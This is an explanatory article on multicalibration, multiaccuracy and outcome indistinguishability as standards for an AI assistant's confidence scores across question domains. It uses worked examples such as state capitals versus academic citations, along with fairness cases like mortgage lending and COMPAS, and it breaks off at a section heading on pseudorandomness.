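# Multicalibration and related group-wise standards for an AI assistant's confidence across domains

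## Why is it not enough for confidence to be right on average?

Multicalibration is a standard that requires predicted probabilities to be right on average, at every confidence level, within each of many overlapping groups of cases. It came from research on algorithmic fairness, where the cases are people and the predictions are about outcomes such as loan repayment. Researchers have since applied it to the large language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this setting, each case is a question and the assistant's answer, and the prediction is the probability that the answer is correct.

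People use an assistant's confidence to decide which answers to check. For this to work, the confidence has to match the assistant's reliability on the kind of question being asked. The usual standard, calibration over all questions together, does not guarantee this.

### Confidence scores and marginal calibration

A confidence score is a function that gives each case a number between 0 and 1, which here estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The number may come from the assistant's own words ("I am 80% sure"), from the probabilities the underlying model assigns to candidate words, or from a separate program that rates the answer afterwards. These sources can disagree, but the definitions below apply to any of them.

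*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why it is too much to require that the score equal the true probability of correctness for every answer. First, a particular answer to a particular question may simply be right or wrong, so that its "probability" is 1 or 0. Second, a program would generally have to see every possible question to learn the right number for each one.

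Calibration retreats to something that an evaluator can check. It sets the individual answer aside and looks at all the answers that share a score. All the cases that receive the same score form a level set. A score is marginally calibrated when, for every value p that it takes, a share p of the answers in that level set are correct:

P(answer is correct | score = p) = p

The condition is called "marginal" because it considers only the score, not the subject of the question or the person asking.

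This condition is weak but useful in practice. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. For someone who knows the true probability of rain, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. If the forecast is merely calibrated, applying the same rule to the forecast is still best for someone who has no other information. This result holds for any set of losses, so a calibrated forecast can serve many people with different stakes. However, it does not guarantee that the rule is best for people who have other information.

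### Two ways to measure the gap

The best-known measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each confidence score, an evaluator takes the absolute difference between the score and the share of answers with that score that are correct, then averages these differences, weighting each by how often the score occurs. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. Since few answers share the same score, evaluators usually group answers into bins by score (70–80%, 80–90% and so on) and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin.

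ECE is popular, but it can change sharply when an assistant's scores barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. For an assistant, these could be a question it always gets wrong and one it always gets right. If it gives both a score of 50%, its ECE is zero. If the scores change to 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second, each score applies to only one question, with an accuracy of 0% or 100%, and the ECE jumps to 0.499. Binning the scores doesn't fix this, because the result then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. The jump is a defect of the measure, but the example also shows how little an ECE of zero establishes, since the 50% score was right on average but didn't help a user judge either answer.

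The Brier score, which the meteorological literature has used since Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Take a level set with score p in which a share a of the answers are correct. The mean squared difference within it is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which rearranges to (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all level sets, with nₖ answers in level set k and N answers in total, gives the form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out:

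Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² + (1/N) Σₖ nₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The sum with (pₖ − aₖ)² is the squared calibration error. The sum with aₖ(1 − aₖ) is the variance among answers with the same score, often called refinement loss. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the split to work by Sanders in 1963.

A confidence score can do well on calibration error and badly on remaining variance. An assistant that is right 80% of the time can give every answer 80% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives the general formula q(1 − q) for a score that always equals the overall success rate q. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction using two terms from psychology. Metacognitive calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, while metacognitive sensitivity, which a constant score lacks, is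 the tendency for confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### An 80% score that is wrong in both domains

Detommaso and colleagues explain why marginal calibration is too weak for language models by comparing two topics, the capitals of US states and citations to the academic literature for theorems in functional analysis. An assistant is likely to be far better at the capitals. The paper gives no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative.

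Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and attaches 80% confidence to every answer. Half the questions are about state capitals, and it gets 96% of them (480) right. The other half ask for academic citations, and it gets 64% of them (320) right. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so the 80% score is perfectly calibrated on average and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the score is 16 points too low for capitals and 16 points too high for citations.

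Two alternative scores for the same 1,000 answers make the comparison clearer.

| Confidence on capitals | Confidence on citations | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Remaining variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 96% | 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.1344 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.1344 | 0.1360 |

The flat 80% score and the one that is right in each domain have the same ECE because both are calibrated. Both can be calibrated, though one puts 80% on a citation and the other 64%, because they sort the answers into different level sets. The 100%/60% score has the worst ECE, although it is much closer to the truth in both domains than the flat score and has a clearly better Brier score.

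The Brier score reflects the problem, but not in its calibration term. Using the flat score instead of the score that is right in each domain worsens the Brier score by 0.0256, the square of the 16-point error (0.16²). The classic decomposition counts that loss as part of the remaining variance, where it looks like ordinary unpredictability. Kull and Flach proposed a finer decomposition in 2015, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) contrasts with the classic one. It has a separate term, grouping loss, for the loss from giving one score to answers with different chances of being right.

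The difference matters to users because the calibration guarantee covers a particular mixture of questions, and hardly any user asks that exact mixture. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and relying on a wrong one loses four. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 25%. At 80% confidence the user does not check, and loses an average of 0.8 minutes per answer over the whole mixture, which is the best anyone can do with the score alone. But a mathematician who asks only for citations and doesn't check them loses 1.44 minutes per answer, and would do better to check every one. A user who asks the whole mixture, but checks the citations and trusts the capitals, loses an average of 0.58 minutes per answer.

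Errors on a small group may also have little effect on the average, even when no opposite errors cancel them. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall result much. If 2% of questions are of one kind and the assistant is 30 points overconfident on them, that adds at most 0.006 to the ECE. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses an average over domains as its main measure because, in a pooled figure, easy domains with high accuracy would mask poor calibration in harder ones.

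Cancelling errors occur in real models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to computer-security questions on which its confidence score lay between 70% and 80%. Mean confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers and 90.6% on the remaining 53 answers, with almost the same mean confidence in both sets. The sample is small, but the researchers had already corrected this score topic by topic, so overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out within a domain as narrow as computer security.

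How common the pattern is depends on the model and the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for regions of over- and underconfidence in twelve base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. Some other pairs showed mostly uniform overconfidence, which a pooled check would catch. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had notably worse calibration in law and engineering, while most other subjects looked much alike. The problem in the capitals-and-citations case is therefore neither rare nor universal, and nobody can tell from the pooled figure alone whether it is present.

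### Where the idea of groups came from

The same difficulty arose earlier in decisions about people. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, and its main example is a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. In some protected community, people are on average financially disadvantaged and unlikely to repay. An algorithm that maximises the bank's returns may focus on telling good borrowers from bad ones elsewhere, where there is more to gain, and assign everyone in the community the same low probability.

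If that number equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is calibrated for the community, but the members who would have repaid still get no loan. The flat 80% score had the same problem, but here someone has already checked calibration inside the group that seemed to need protection and found nothing wrong. Checking a few groups defined in advance, by race or gender for example, is therefore too coarse.

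Protecting every conceivable subgroup is also impossible, because it would require nearly perfect predictions, which a small sample of labelled cases can't supply. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, points to a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed their potential, or they may have been lucky. As a middle ground, the researchers require accurate predictions for every sufficiently large set that an efficient computation could have picked out from the data beforehand, and for no others. Such a set could be everyone with a particular combination of four attributes, or everyone a small decision tree selects. The sets may overlap, and they need not be defined by any sensitive attribute. In the mortgage case, if a simple rule picks out the qualified members of the community, the predictions for them have to be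 accurate.

Fairness researchers had a rival standard at the time, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call balance. Roughly, it requires that people with the same outcome receive the same average prediction whichever group they belong to. Except in degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both balance and calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for strengthening calibration instead, using an invented forecast for two cities. City A gets an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, city B gets 20%, and it rains on eight days and two days respectively. Nobody could have forecast better without knowing more, yet the forecast violates balance, because the dry days had an 80% chance of rain in A and 20% in B. Likewise, if an assistant's confidence is right in each domain of the earlier example, it gives a wrong answer about a capital with 96% confidence and a wrong citation with 64%,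 a difference that looks like a double standard only after somebody has looked up the answers.

The guarantee's inventors acknowledge its limits. It addresses discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, but it does not correct bias already in the data. It does little for a group if the records contain too few of its members or no attribute that identifies the qualified ones. Similarly, if the answer key used to check an assistant is faulty, confidence that matches the key in every domain is still wrong.

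### Meta-calibration

From here on, meta-calibration means the match between an assistant's stated confidence and its actual accuracy in each domain. The flat 80% score fails this test and the 96%/64% score passes it. Machine-learning papers also use this term and similar ones for other things. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) describes a way of using meta-learning to tune the training process so that the finished model is better calibrated. *Meta-Cal* (2021) presents a method that corrects a finished classifier's probabilities with the help of a model that ranks its cases. Neither paper is about domains in the sense used here.

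Multicalibration is a natural candidate for the exact version of this aim, with kinds of question in place of groups of people. It may not be the right target, because someone has to choose the list of domains, and an assistant could have accurate confidence in every one of them and still handle a disagreement with a user badly. Each added domain also requires more computation and more answers that people have labeled as right or wrong, since confidence has to be accurate there too.

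## What exactly do multiaccuracy and multicalibration require?

Both standards start from a list of groups. For an assistant, a group is the set of question-answer pairs that satisfy a yes-or-no rule, such as "the question is about medicine". The rule may use only information available when the assistant answers. Groups can overlap. Detommaso and colleagues mention a question that needs high-school knowledge and is about mathematics, so it belongs to two groups.

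Let x be a question together with the assistant's answer, f(x) the confidence score, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, the difference y − f(x) is +0.2 for a correct answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Both standards require these differences to average to zero, but over different sets of answers.

### The two definitions

A score is multiaccurate if, for every group g on the list,

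E[y − f(x) | x is in g] = 0

Here E is the average, and the condition after the bar restricts it to cases in g. Mean confidence in each listed group must therefore equal the share of correct answers in that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called this "multi-AE", for accuracy in expectation, and Detommaso and colleagues call it group-conditional unbiasedness.

A score is multicalibrated if, for every group g on the list and every score v that occurs in g,

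E[y − v | x is in g and f(x) = v] = 0

Multicalibration requires that 90% of the medical answers given with 90% confidence be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level and in every other group.

Suppose an assistant answers 200 medical questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 50% confidence, and 70 answers at each confidence level are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the confidence score is multiaccurate on medicine. It is not multicalibrated, because it is 20 points too high at the 90% level and 20 points too low at the 50% level. A doctor who checks only the answers with confidence below 80% would expect 10 errors among the 100 she leaves unchecked, but there would be 30.

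Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, since a group's overall average is a weighted average of its averages at each confidence level. If "all questions" is one of the groups, multicalibration also implies marginal calibration.

### Measuring the error

A score estimated from a limited number of labelled answers won't meet either condition exactly, so papers state how much error they allow. They measure that error in different ways, so the numbers are not interchangeable.

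Suppose a score is off by 1 percentage point on 90% of a group's answers and by 30 points on the other 10%. The worst error is 0.30. The average absolute error, which is the ECE within the group, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. The average squared error is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0091, and its square root is 0.095. For the same score, one paper could therefore report a multicalibration error of 0.04 using the average absolute error, and another could report 0.01 using the average squared error.

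Detommaso and colleagues use the squared version because it is directly related to the Brier score. The square root of the average squared error is never smaller than the average absolute error, so a limit on the squared error also limits the absolute error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this fact to convert earlier papers' guarantees to a common scale.

For a tolerance α, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require the error to be at most α at every confidence level, after setting aside up to a share α of the group. The group above passes at α = 0.1 because the 10% of answers with the 30-point error can be set aside. They allow this exception because some confidence levels contain hardly any cases. In their working version of the definition, they sort the scores into bins of width λ and ignore any bin that holds less than a share αλ of the group. With ten bins and α =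 0.05, the threshold is 0.5% of the group, so the ignored bins can't hold more than 5% of it in total.

They also explain why the tolerance has to apply to the average error at each level, not to that error multiplied by the level's share of all cases. Under the multiplied version, a predictor could spread its predictions over 1,000 different scores, each covering 0.1% of the cases. A score that was 50 percentage points off would count as an error of only 0.0005, and every level would pass. ECE avoids this problem differently, by adding up the weighted errors of all the levels.

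### Small groups get weaker protection

Many definitions multiply a group's error by its mass μ, the share of all cases that fall in the group. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the multicalibration error is the largest such product over all groups on the list:

multicalibration error = max over g of (μ of g × ECE inside g)

If this number is ε, the ECE inside a group of mass μ can be as large as ε/μ. Detommaso and colleagues' definition has a similar effect. It requires the average squared error in a group to stay below α/μ, so the square root of that average must stay below √(α/μ). The table compares these two limits for ε = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, so that both allow an error of one percentage point over all questions together.

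| Group's share of all questions | Allowed average absolute error, ε/μ | Allowed root of average squared error, √(α/μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 50% | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 4.5 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 10 points |

For a domain with 1% of the questions, the limit in the middle column allows any error. An assistant could be certain of every answer in that domain and wrong every time, and its multicalibration error would still be only 0.01. The squared version loosens more slowly as groups shrink, but an error of ten points would still matter to someone who asks only about that domain.

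Errors are weighted by mass because a small group supplies few labelled answers, which makes its error hard to measure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deal with the same problem by setting a minimum mass γ. Every group above the minimum gets the same tolerance α, and groups below it get no guarantee. A stated minimum is easier to work with for a developer who cares about a rare domain, because it is clear whether the domain is covered.

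Another approach is to measure how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a measure by Guy and colleagues that finds, for each group, the range of scores where predictions and outcomes diverge most. It divides that gap by the variation expected from chance and reports the largest result over all groups. The result depends heavily on group size. If a score of 80% is 16 points too high on 50 answers, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If it is 3 points too high on 5,000 answers, the gap is about 5.3 standard errors, so the smaller error in points ranks first. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting whether a score is miscalibrated anywhere than for finding where users are worst served.

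### Standards between the two

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, put multiaccuracy and multicalibration into one formula. For every group function c and every weight function w on two chosen lists, it requires

|E[c(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

The function c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, and the weight w depends only on the confidence score. The formula averages over all cases, so it also gives small groups weaker protection. It becomes multiaccuracy if the only weight is the constant 1, and multicalibration if each weight is 1 in one narrow range of scores and 0 elsewhere. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adds that ordinary ECE is the case with one group containing every case and all possible weights with values between −1 and 1.

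Weights that change only gradually with the score give smooth multicalibration, which avoids the sudden jumps of ECE. In the earlier example, moving two scores from 50% to 49.9% and 50.1% raised the ECE from zero to 0.499. The new scores are only 0.002 apart, so a gradual weight can differ by at most 0.002 between them, and the smooth error is at most ½ × 0.499 × 0.002, or about 0.0005.

Low-degree multicalibration uses powers of the score as weights. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds the weight w = f(x), and with it the condition

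E[c(x) · f(x) · (y − f(x))] ≈ 0

The 200 medical answers fail this. The 90% level contributes 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.18 and the 50% level contributes 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = +0.10, which average −0.04 within the group.

Gopalan and colleagues show that this extra condition rules out a common kind of overconfidence, in which the score varies more within a group than the true probabilities do. Let f be the score and f\* the true probability that each answer is correct. Within a group, the degree-2 condition makes the average of f · f\* equal to the average of f². Since the average of (f − f\*)² can't be negative, expanding it shows that the average of f² is at most the average of f\*². The means of f and f\* are also equal, so the variance of f is at most the variance of f\*. If every medical answer had a true 70% chance of being correct, a score that met the condition exactly would have to give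 all of them 70%.

A score can meet the degree-2 condition and still be wrong at particular confidence levels. Suppose a score assigns confidences of 50%, 70% and 90% to equal numbers of medical answers, and the accuracies at those levels are 55%, 60% and 95%. Accuracy minus confidence is then +5, −10 and +5 points. These differences average zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the confidences, so the score meets the degree-2 condition even though it is 10 points too high at the 70% level. Higher degrees are stricter, and the degree-3 condition rules this score out.

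Calibrated multiaccuracy takes a different middle course. It requires multiaccuracy in every listed group and calibration over all questions together, but not calibration inside each group. The following score meets it, with equal numbers of answers in the four combinations of domain and confidence:

| Domain | Accuracy at 80% confidence | Accuracy at 60% confidence | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
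| Medicine | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Law | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Both together | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70% in each domain, and the score is calibrated overall (bottom row). But medical answers with 80% confidence are correct only 70% of the time. This is a serious gap for meta-calibration, because a user who asks only medical questions would trust these answers too much.

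*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiaccuracy alone can do badly when a score is used as a yes-or-no forecast, with everything above 50% counted as "correct". Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and the assistant always gets the first kind wrong and the other three right. Its score is 0% on the second kind and 100% on the rest. Over all questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. However, the forecast is right only half the time, while assuming that every answer is correct would be right 75% of the time.

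In that small example, a user could still learn something by reinterpreting the scores. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a harder case in which one of the listed rules correlates substantially with the outcome, but no reinterpretation of the multiaccurate score correlates with the outcome. Also requiring overall calibration solves the problem and makes the forecast at least as good as the best rule on the list. This works because a calibrated score can fail to predict outcomes only if it stays close to 50%, and multiaccuracy forces it away from 50% when a listed rule predicts them. The researchers call the combination a "Goldilocks zone" because it is about as hard to achieve as multiaccuracy alone and developers can reach it with standard software.

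### What overlapping groups leave open

Full multicalibration also has gaps, and the simplest of them comes from overlap. Suppose the list contains "medicine", "recent events" and "all questions". The first two groups divide the questions into four cells, and here each cell holds a quarter of them. The assistant gives every answer 70% confidence, and its accuracy is as follows:

| | Recent events | Not recent |
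|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50% | 90% |
| Not medicine | 90% | 50% |

Suppose an assistant reports 70% confidence in every answer, and its accuracy is 70% in medicine, 70% on recent events and 70% overall. Its confidence is then perfectly multicalibrated on those three groups. But on recent medical questions, such as those about a newly approved drug, it is right only half the time, so its confidence is 20 points too high. A developer who checked medicine and recent events separately would miss this error.

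Adding "recent medical questions" to the list fixes this. The errors in the other three cells must then also be zero, because each of those cells is what remains when groups with zero error are removed from a larger group with zero error. Giving each cell the right score, 50% or 90%, would also lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that k groups can divide the cases into as many as 2ᵏ cells. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells and twenty can produce more than a million, most of which would contain too few labelled answers to check. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations matter and list them, because multicalibration applies only to listed groups, and listing two groups does not automatically include their combination.

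### From domain averages to single answers

If the domains don't overlap, an easy way to be perfectly multicalibrated on them is to give every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy of its domain. The 96%/64% score in the capitals-and-citations example does this. It shows users which domains to be careful in, but it doesn't help them tell a real citation from an invented one, because both get 64%.

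As in the mortgage case, multicalibration requires a finer distinction within a group only when a rule on the list can make it. For Fedorova and colleagues' computer-security questions, that rule would have to depend on the model's written reasoning, and a list of topics alone contains no such rule.

Adding smaller and smaller groups eventually makes every case its own group, and multicalibration then requires the score to equal the true probability for each case. The true probabilities satisfy multicalibration on any list of groups, but we can't learn them from a small sample, because a single labelled answer shows only whether the assistant was right that time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the list to groups that a simple rule can pick out. They consider it unreasonable to require calibration on a random set of people, for example, because describing such a set takes about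 as much information as listing the whole population.

Which groups are chosen matters more than how many there are. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a setting in which a fairly short list of groups is enough to push the score close to the true probabilities. The cases are ordered so that the true probability rises step by step, and the groups are chosen so that together they can approximate every cut-off point in that order. The average distance between the score and the true probability is then at most the multicalibration error times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Real questions don't come in such an order, but the result suggests that groups which track difficulty may improve the scores on individual answers more than a long list of subjects would.

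### Why not require equal error rates?

Balance, a rival fairness standard, is a version of equal error rates for probabilities. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) splits it into two conditions. The average score among people with a positive outcome must be the same in every group, and so must the average score among people with a negative outcome.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' rain forecast, with rain on 80% of days in city A and 20% in city B, was calibrated but not balanced. No cleverer forecast can avoid the conflict without being perfect. Let p be the share of rainy days in a city, m₁ the average forecast on its rainy days and m₀ the average forecast on its dry days. If the overall average forecast is right, then p = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀, which rearranges to

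m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁)

The factor p/(1 − p) is 4 in city A and ¼ in city B. Balance requires both cities to have the same m₀ and m₁, so 4(1 − m₁) must equal ¼(1 − m₁). The only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, a forecast that is certain and correct every day. This argument depends only on the average forecast in each city, so balance conflicts even with multiaccuracy whenever the groups have different base rates.

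The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) examines COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, and derives the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool marks as high-risk. FNR is the share of reoffenders it doesn't mark as high-risk, and PPV is the share of those marked high-risk who do reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, FPR would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

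Balance is a poor target for an assistant's confidence across domains. The flat 80% score from the capitals-and-citations example satisfies it, since every answer gets 80%, while the score that is right in each domain violates it. A developer who insisted on balance would favour the flat score, which hides the difference between domains that users need to know about.

The choice is harder when the groups are people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss a company that predicts genetic disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that the predictions should be accurate in both populations, even if this means more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews, since lowering the predicted risk to equalise error rates would help nobody. But they accept that in other cases a difference in outcomes may come from past discrimination,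 for example when discrimination has kept a community's salaries low and its members repay fewer loans as a result. Equalising error rates can then be a deliberate way to correct for that discrimination.

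## What is outcome indistinguishability, and what does it add?

Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), is a standard for confidence scores based on a list of tests, rather than the list of groups used in multiaccuracy and multicalibration. If an assistant's scores are good, no test on the list should be able to distinguish its real record of right and wrong answers from a simulated record generated with those scores. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are the two weakest versions of this standard. The framework also offers an account of what 80% can mean for a single answer that is already either right or wrong, which the group definitions don't address because they only concern averages.

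### The definition, and one test by hand

A randomly chosen question, paired with the assistant's answer, has a real outcome of 1 or 0, as before. A simulated outcome is drawn at random according to the assistant's confidence, without using the answer key, so a confidence of 80% gives a 1 with probability 0.8. A test (Dwork and colleagues call it a distinguisher) is a program that takes the question, the answer and one outcome, either real or simulated, and outputs 0 or 1.

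A confidence score is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|P(A outputs 1 on a real outcome) − P(A outputs 1 on a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the test's advantage. The score passes if the test outputs 1 about equally often on both kinds of outcome. An output of 1 does not itself mean that the score has passed or failed.

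Suppose an assistant has given ten answers, all with 80% confidence:

| Kind of answer | Number of answers | Really correct | Correct in the simulation, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Academic citations | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both together | 10 | 8 | 8 |

A test that outputs 1 whenever the outcome is "correct" has an advantage of zero, because it outputs 1 with probability 8/10 on both real and simulated outcomes. A test that outputs 1 only when the answer is a citation and the outcome is "correct" does so with probability 3/10 on real outcomes and 5/10 × 0.8 = 4/10 on simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.10, so the flat 80% score fails for any ε below 0.10. A score of 100% on capitals and 60% on citations passes both tests with an advantage of zero.

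These tests receive one answer at a time. A test that receives a batch can detect smaller errors, up to a limit. Dwork and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, if no test has an advantage above ε/m on single answers, then no test of the same size has an advantage above ε on m answers together. For example, a limit of 0.001 on single answers gives a limit of 0.1 on batches of 100.

### Four levels of access

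A test may also have access to the predictor, and the standard becomes stricter as that access grows. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. With no access, the board receives only patient files, each with a real or simulated outcome. With sample access, each file also shows the program's prediction for that patient. With oracle access, the board can also run the program on any other patient, real or invented. With code access, it can read the program's code.

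With oracle access to an assistant's confidence score, a test could reword the question and run the score again. Suppose the score for an answer about a drug dose is 90%, but drops below 60% when the question is reworded. A test could output 1 if the score drops like this and the answer is correct. If answers with such unstable scores are right less often than their original scores imply, the test has an advantage. The test must check the outcome as well as the instability, because a test that ignores the outcome outputs 1 equally often on real and simulated outcomes.

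Oracle access is more powerful than sample access in this example because the query depends on the case being tested. Dwork and colleagues also consider an auditor who can query the predictor without limit beforehand but can keep only a short summary. Sample-access tests can match this auditor if the class contains a version of the test for every possible summary.

### Why tests without access amount to multiaccuracy

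Take a group with mass μ, in which a share a of the answers are correct and the mean confidence is c. Consider the test that outputs 1 if the case is in the group and the outcome is 1. On real outcomes this happens with probability μa, and on simulated outcomes with probability μc. The advantage is therefore

μ × |a − c|

which is the group's multiaccuracy error times its mass. In the ten-answer example, dividing the advantage of 0.10 by the citations' mass of 0.5 gives the 20-point error on citations. To guarantee an error of at most α in every listed group, a developer needs one such test per group and a tolerance of α times the mass of the smallest group.

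The argument also has to work in the other direction, from an arbitrary test to groups. Since an outcome is either 1 or 0, a test without access to the predictor is a pair of yes-or-no rules about cases. The first rule picks out the cases where the test would output 1 if the outcome were 1, and the second picks out those where it would output 1 if the outcome were 0. Each rule defines an ordinary group, because applying it doesn't require knowing the outcome. How often the test outputs 1 depends only on how many answers are correct in the first group and how many are wrong in the second. If mean confidence is within ε/2 of accuracy in both groups, the test's advantage is at most ε.

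This translation is useful in practice because it lets an evaluator define a group from a suspicion. If she thinks an assistant is overconfident whenever its answer contains an exact date, she can write a program that looks for dates, without having to decide which subject the problem belongs to.

### Why sample access amounts to multicalibration

In the earlier example of 200 medical answers, half had 90% confidence and half had 50%, and 70% were correct at each level. The test "the answer is correct" outputs 1 with probability 0.70 on both real and simulated outcomes. With sample access, a test can also use the score. The test "the score is 90% and the answer is correct" outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on simulated ones. Dividing this advantage of 0.10 by 0.5, the share of answers with 90% confidence, gives the 20-point calibration error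 at that level.

The general proof repeats the argument for multiaccuracy but replaces each group with a combination of group and confidence level. If the score takes m values, a sample-access test is a collection of 2m yes-or-no rules, one for each combination of score and outcome. Dwork and colleagues show that if the score is multicalibrated on the groups these rules define, with tolerance ε/4, the test's advantage is at most ε.

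Going from tests back to multicalibration is much more demanding. For a tolerance of α, a smallest group of mass γ and m confidence levels, the proof requires every test's advantage to be at most α²γ/m. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a smallest group that holds 5% of the questions and ten confidence levels, this limit is 0.0000125. The limit is so small because errors on rare cases hardly affect a test's advantage, as with the definitions that multiply a group's error by its mass. An evaluator who finds that no test has an advantage above 0.01 has therefore learned little about rare domains.

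### What happens when tests can query the predictor

Dwork and colleagues prove that, for every level of access, there is a predictor that passes the tests. They measure the predictor's size by the number of basic logical operations it needs. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of queries a test may make, and d is the number of bits that describe a case. O(·) omits constant factors.

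| Access | Size of predictor that is enough to pass |
|---|---|
| None | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), for tests of polynomial size |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the process behind the real outcomes is. An assistant's confidence score can therefore be fairly simple and still pass a fixed list of no-access or sample-access tests, even if no simple rule describes when the assistant is right.

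The jump at oracle access comes from how the predictor is built. The construction repairs the predictor whenever a test succeeds, at most about 1/ε² times, and each repair builds the successful test into the new version. If that test makes q queries, each run of it needs q copies of the old predictor to answer them. A repair runs the test twice and also keeps the old predictions, so it multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. With three queries the factor is seven, and ten repairs could make the predictor about 280 million times as large.

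No construction could avoid this kind of growth entirely if a common assumption about counting cliques is true. A clique is a set of people in a network who all know one another. The assumption is that the time needed to count cliques of k people grows roughly like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to k.

The proof splits the cases into blocks. Roughly, the first block covers cliques of three people, the next covers cliques of four, and so on. A test can check a count of four-person cliques without counting them directly. For each person in the network, it queries the predictor for the number of three-person cliques among that person's acquaintances, then adds up the answers and divides by four. Each test uses the predictor's answers in one block to check harder answers in the next, with some extra steps to correct for occasional mistakes. Every test takes little compute,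 but a predictor that passes them all has to count the largest cliques correctly, so passing in this setting is about as hard as computing the real outcomes.

A second proof relies on a weaker assumption, that some problems solvable with limited memory have no fast randomised solution. It applies only when the tolerance is much smaller and the real outcomes are hard to generate.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction tools, such as those used in US courts, should at least be able to query the tool, not just see its past predictions. They prove that queries can expose errors that auditors would miss without them. But their proofs use outcomes designed for that purpose, so we would still need to measure how often an assistant's confidence has faults that only queries would find.

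### The debt to pseudorandomness

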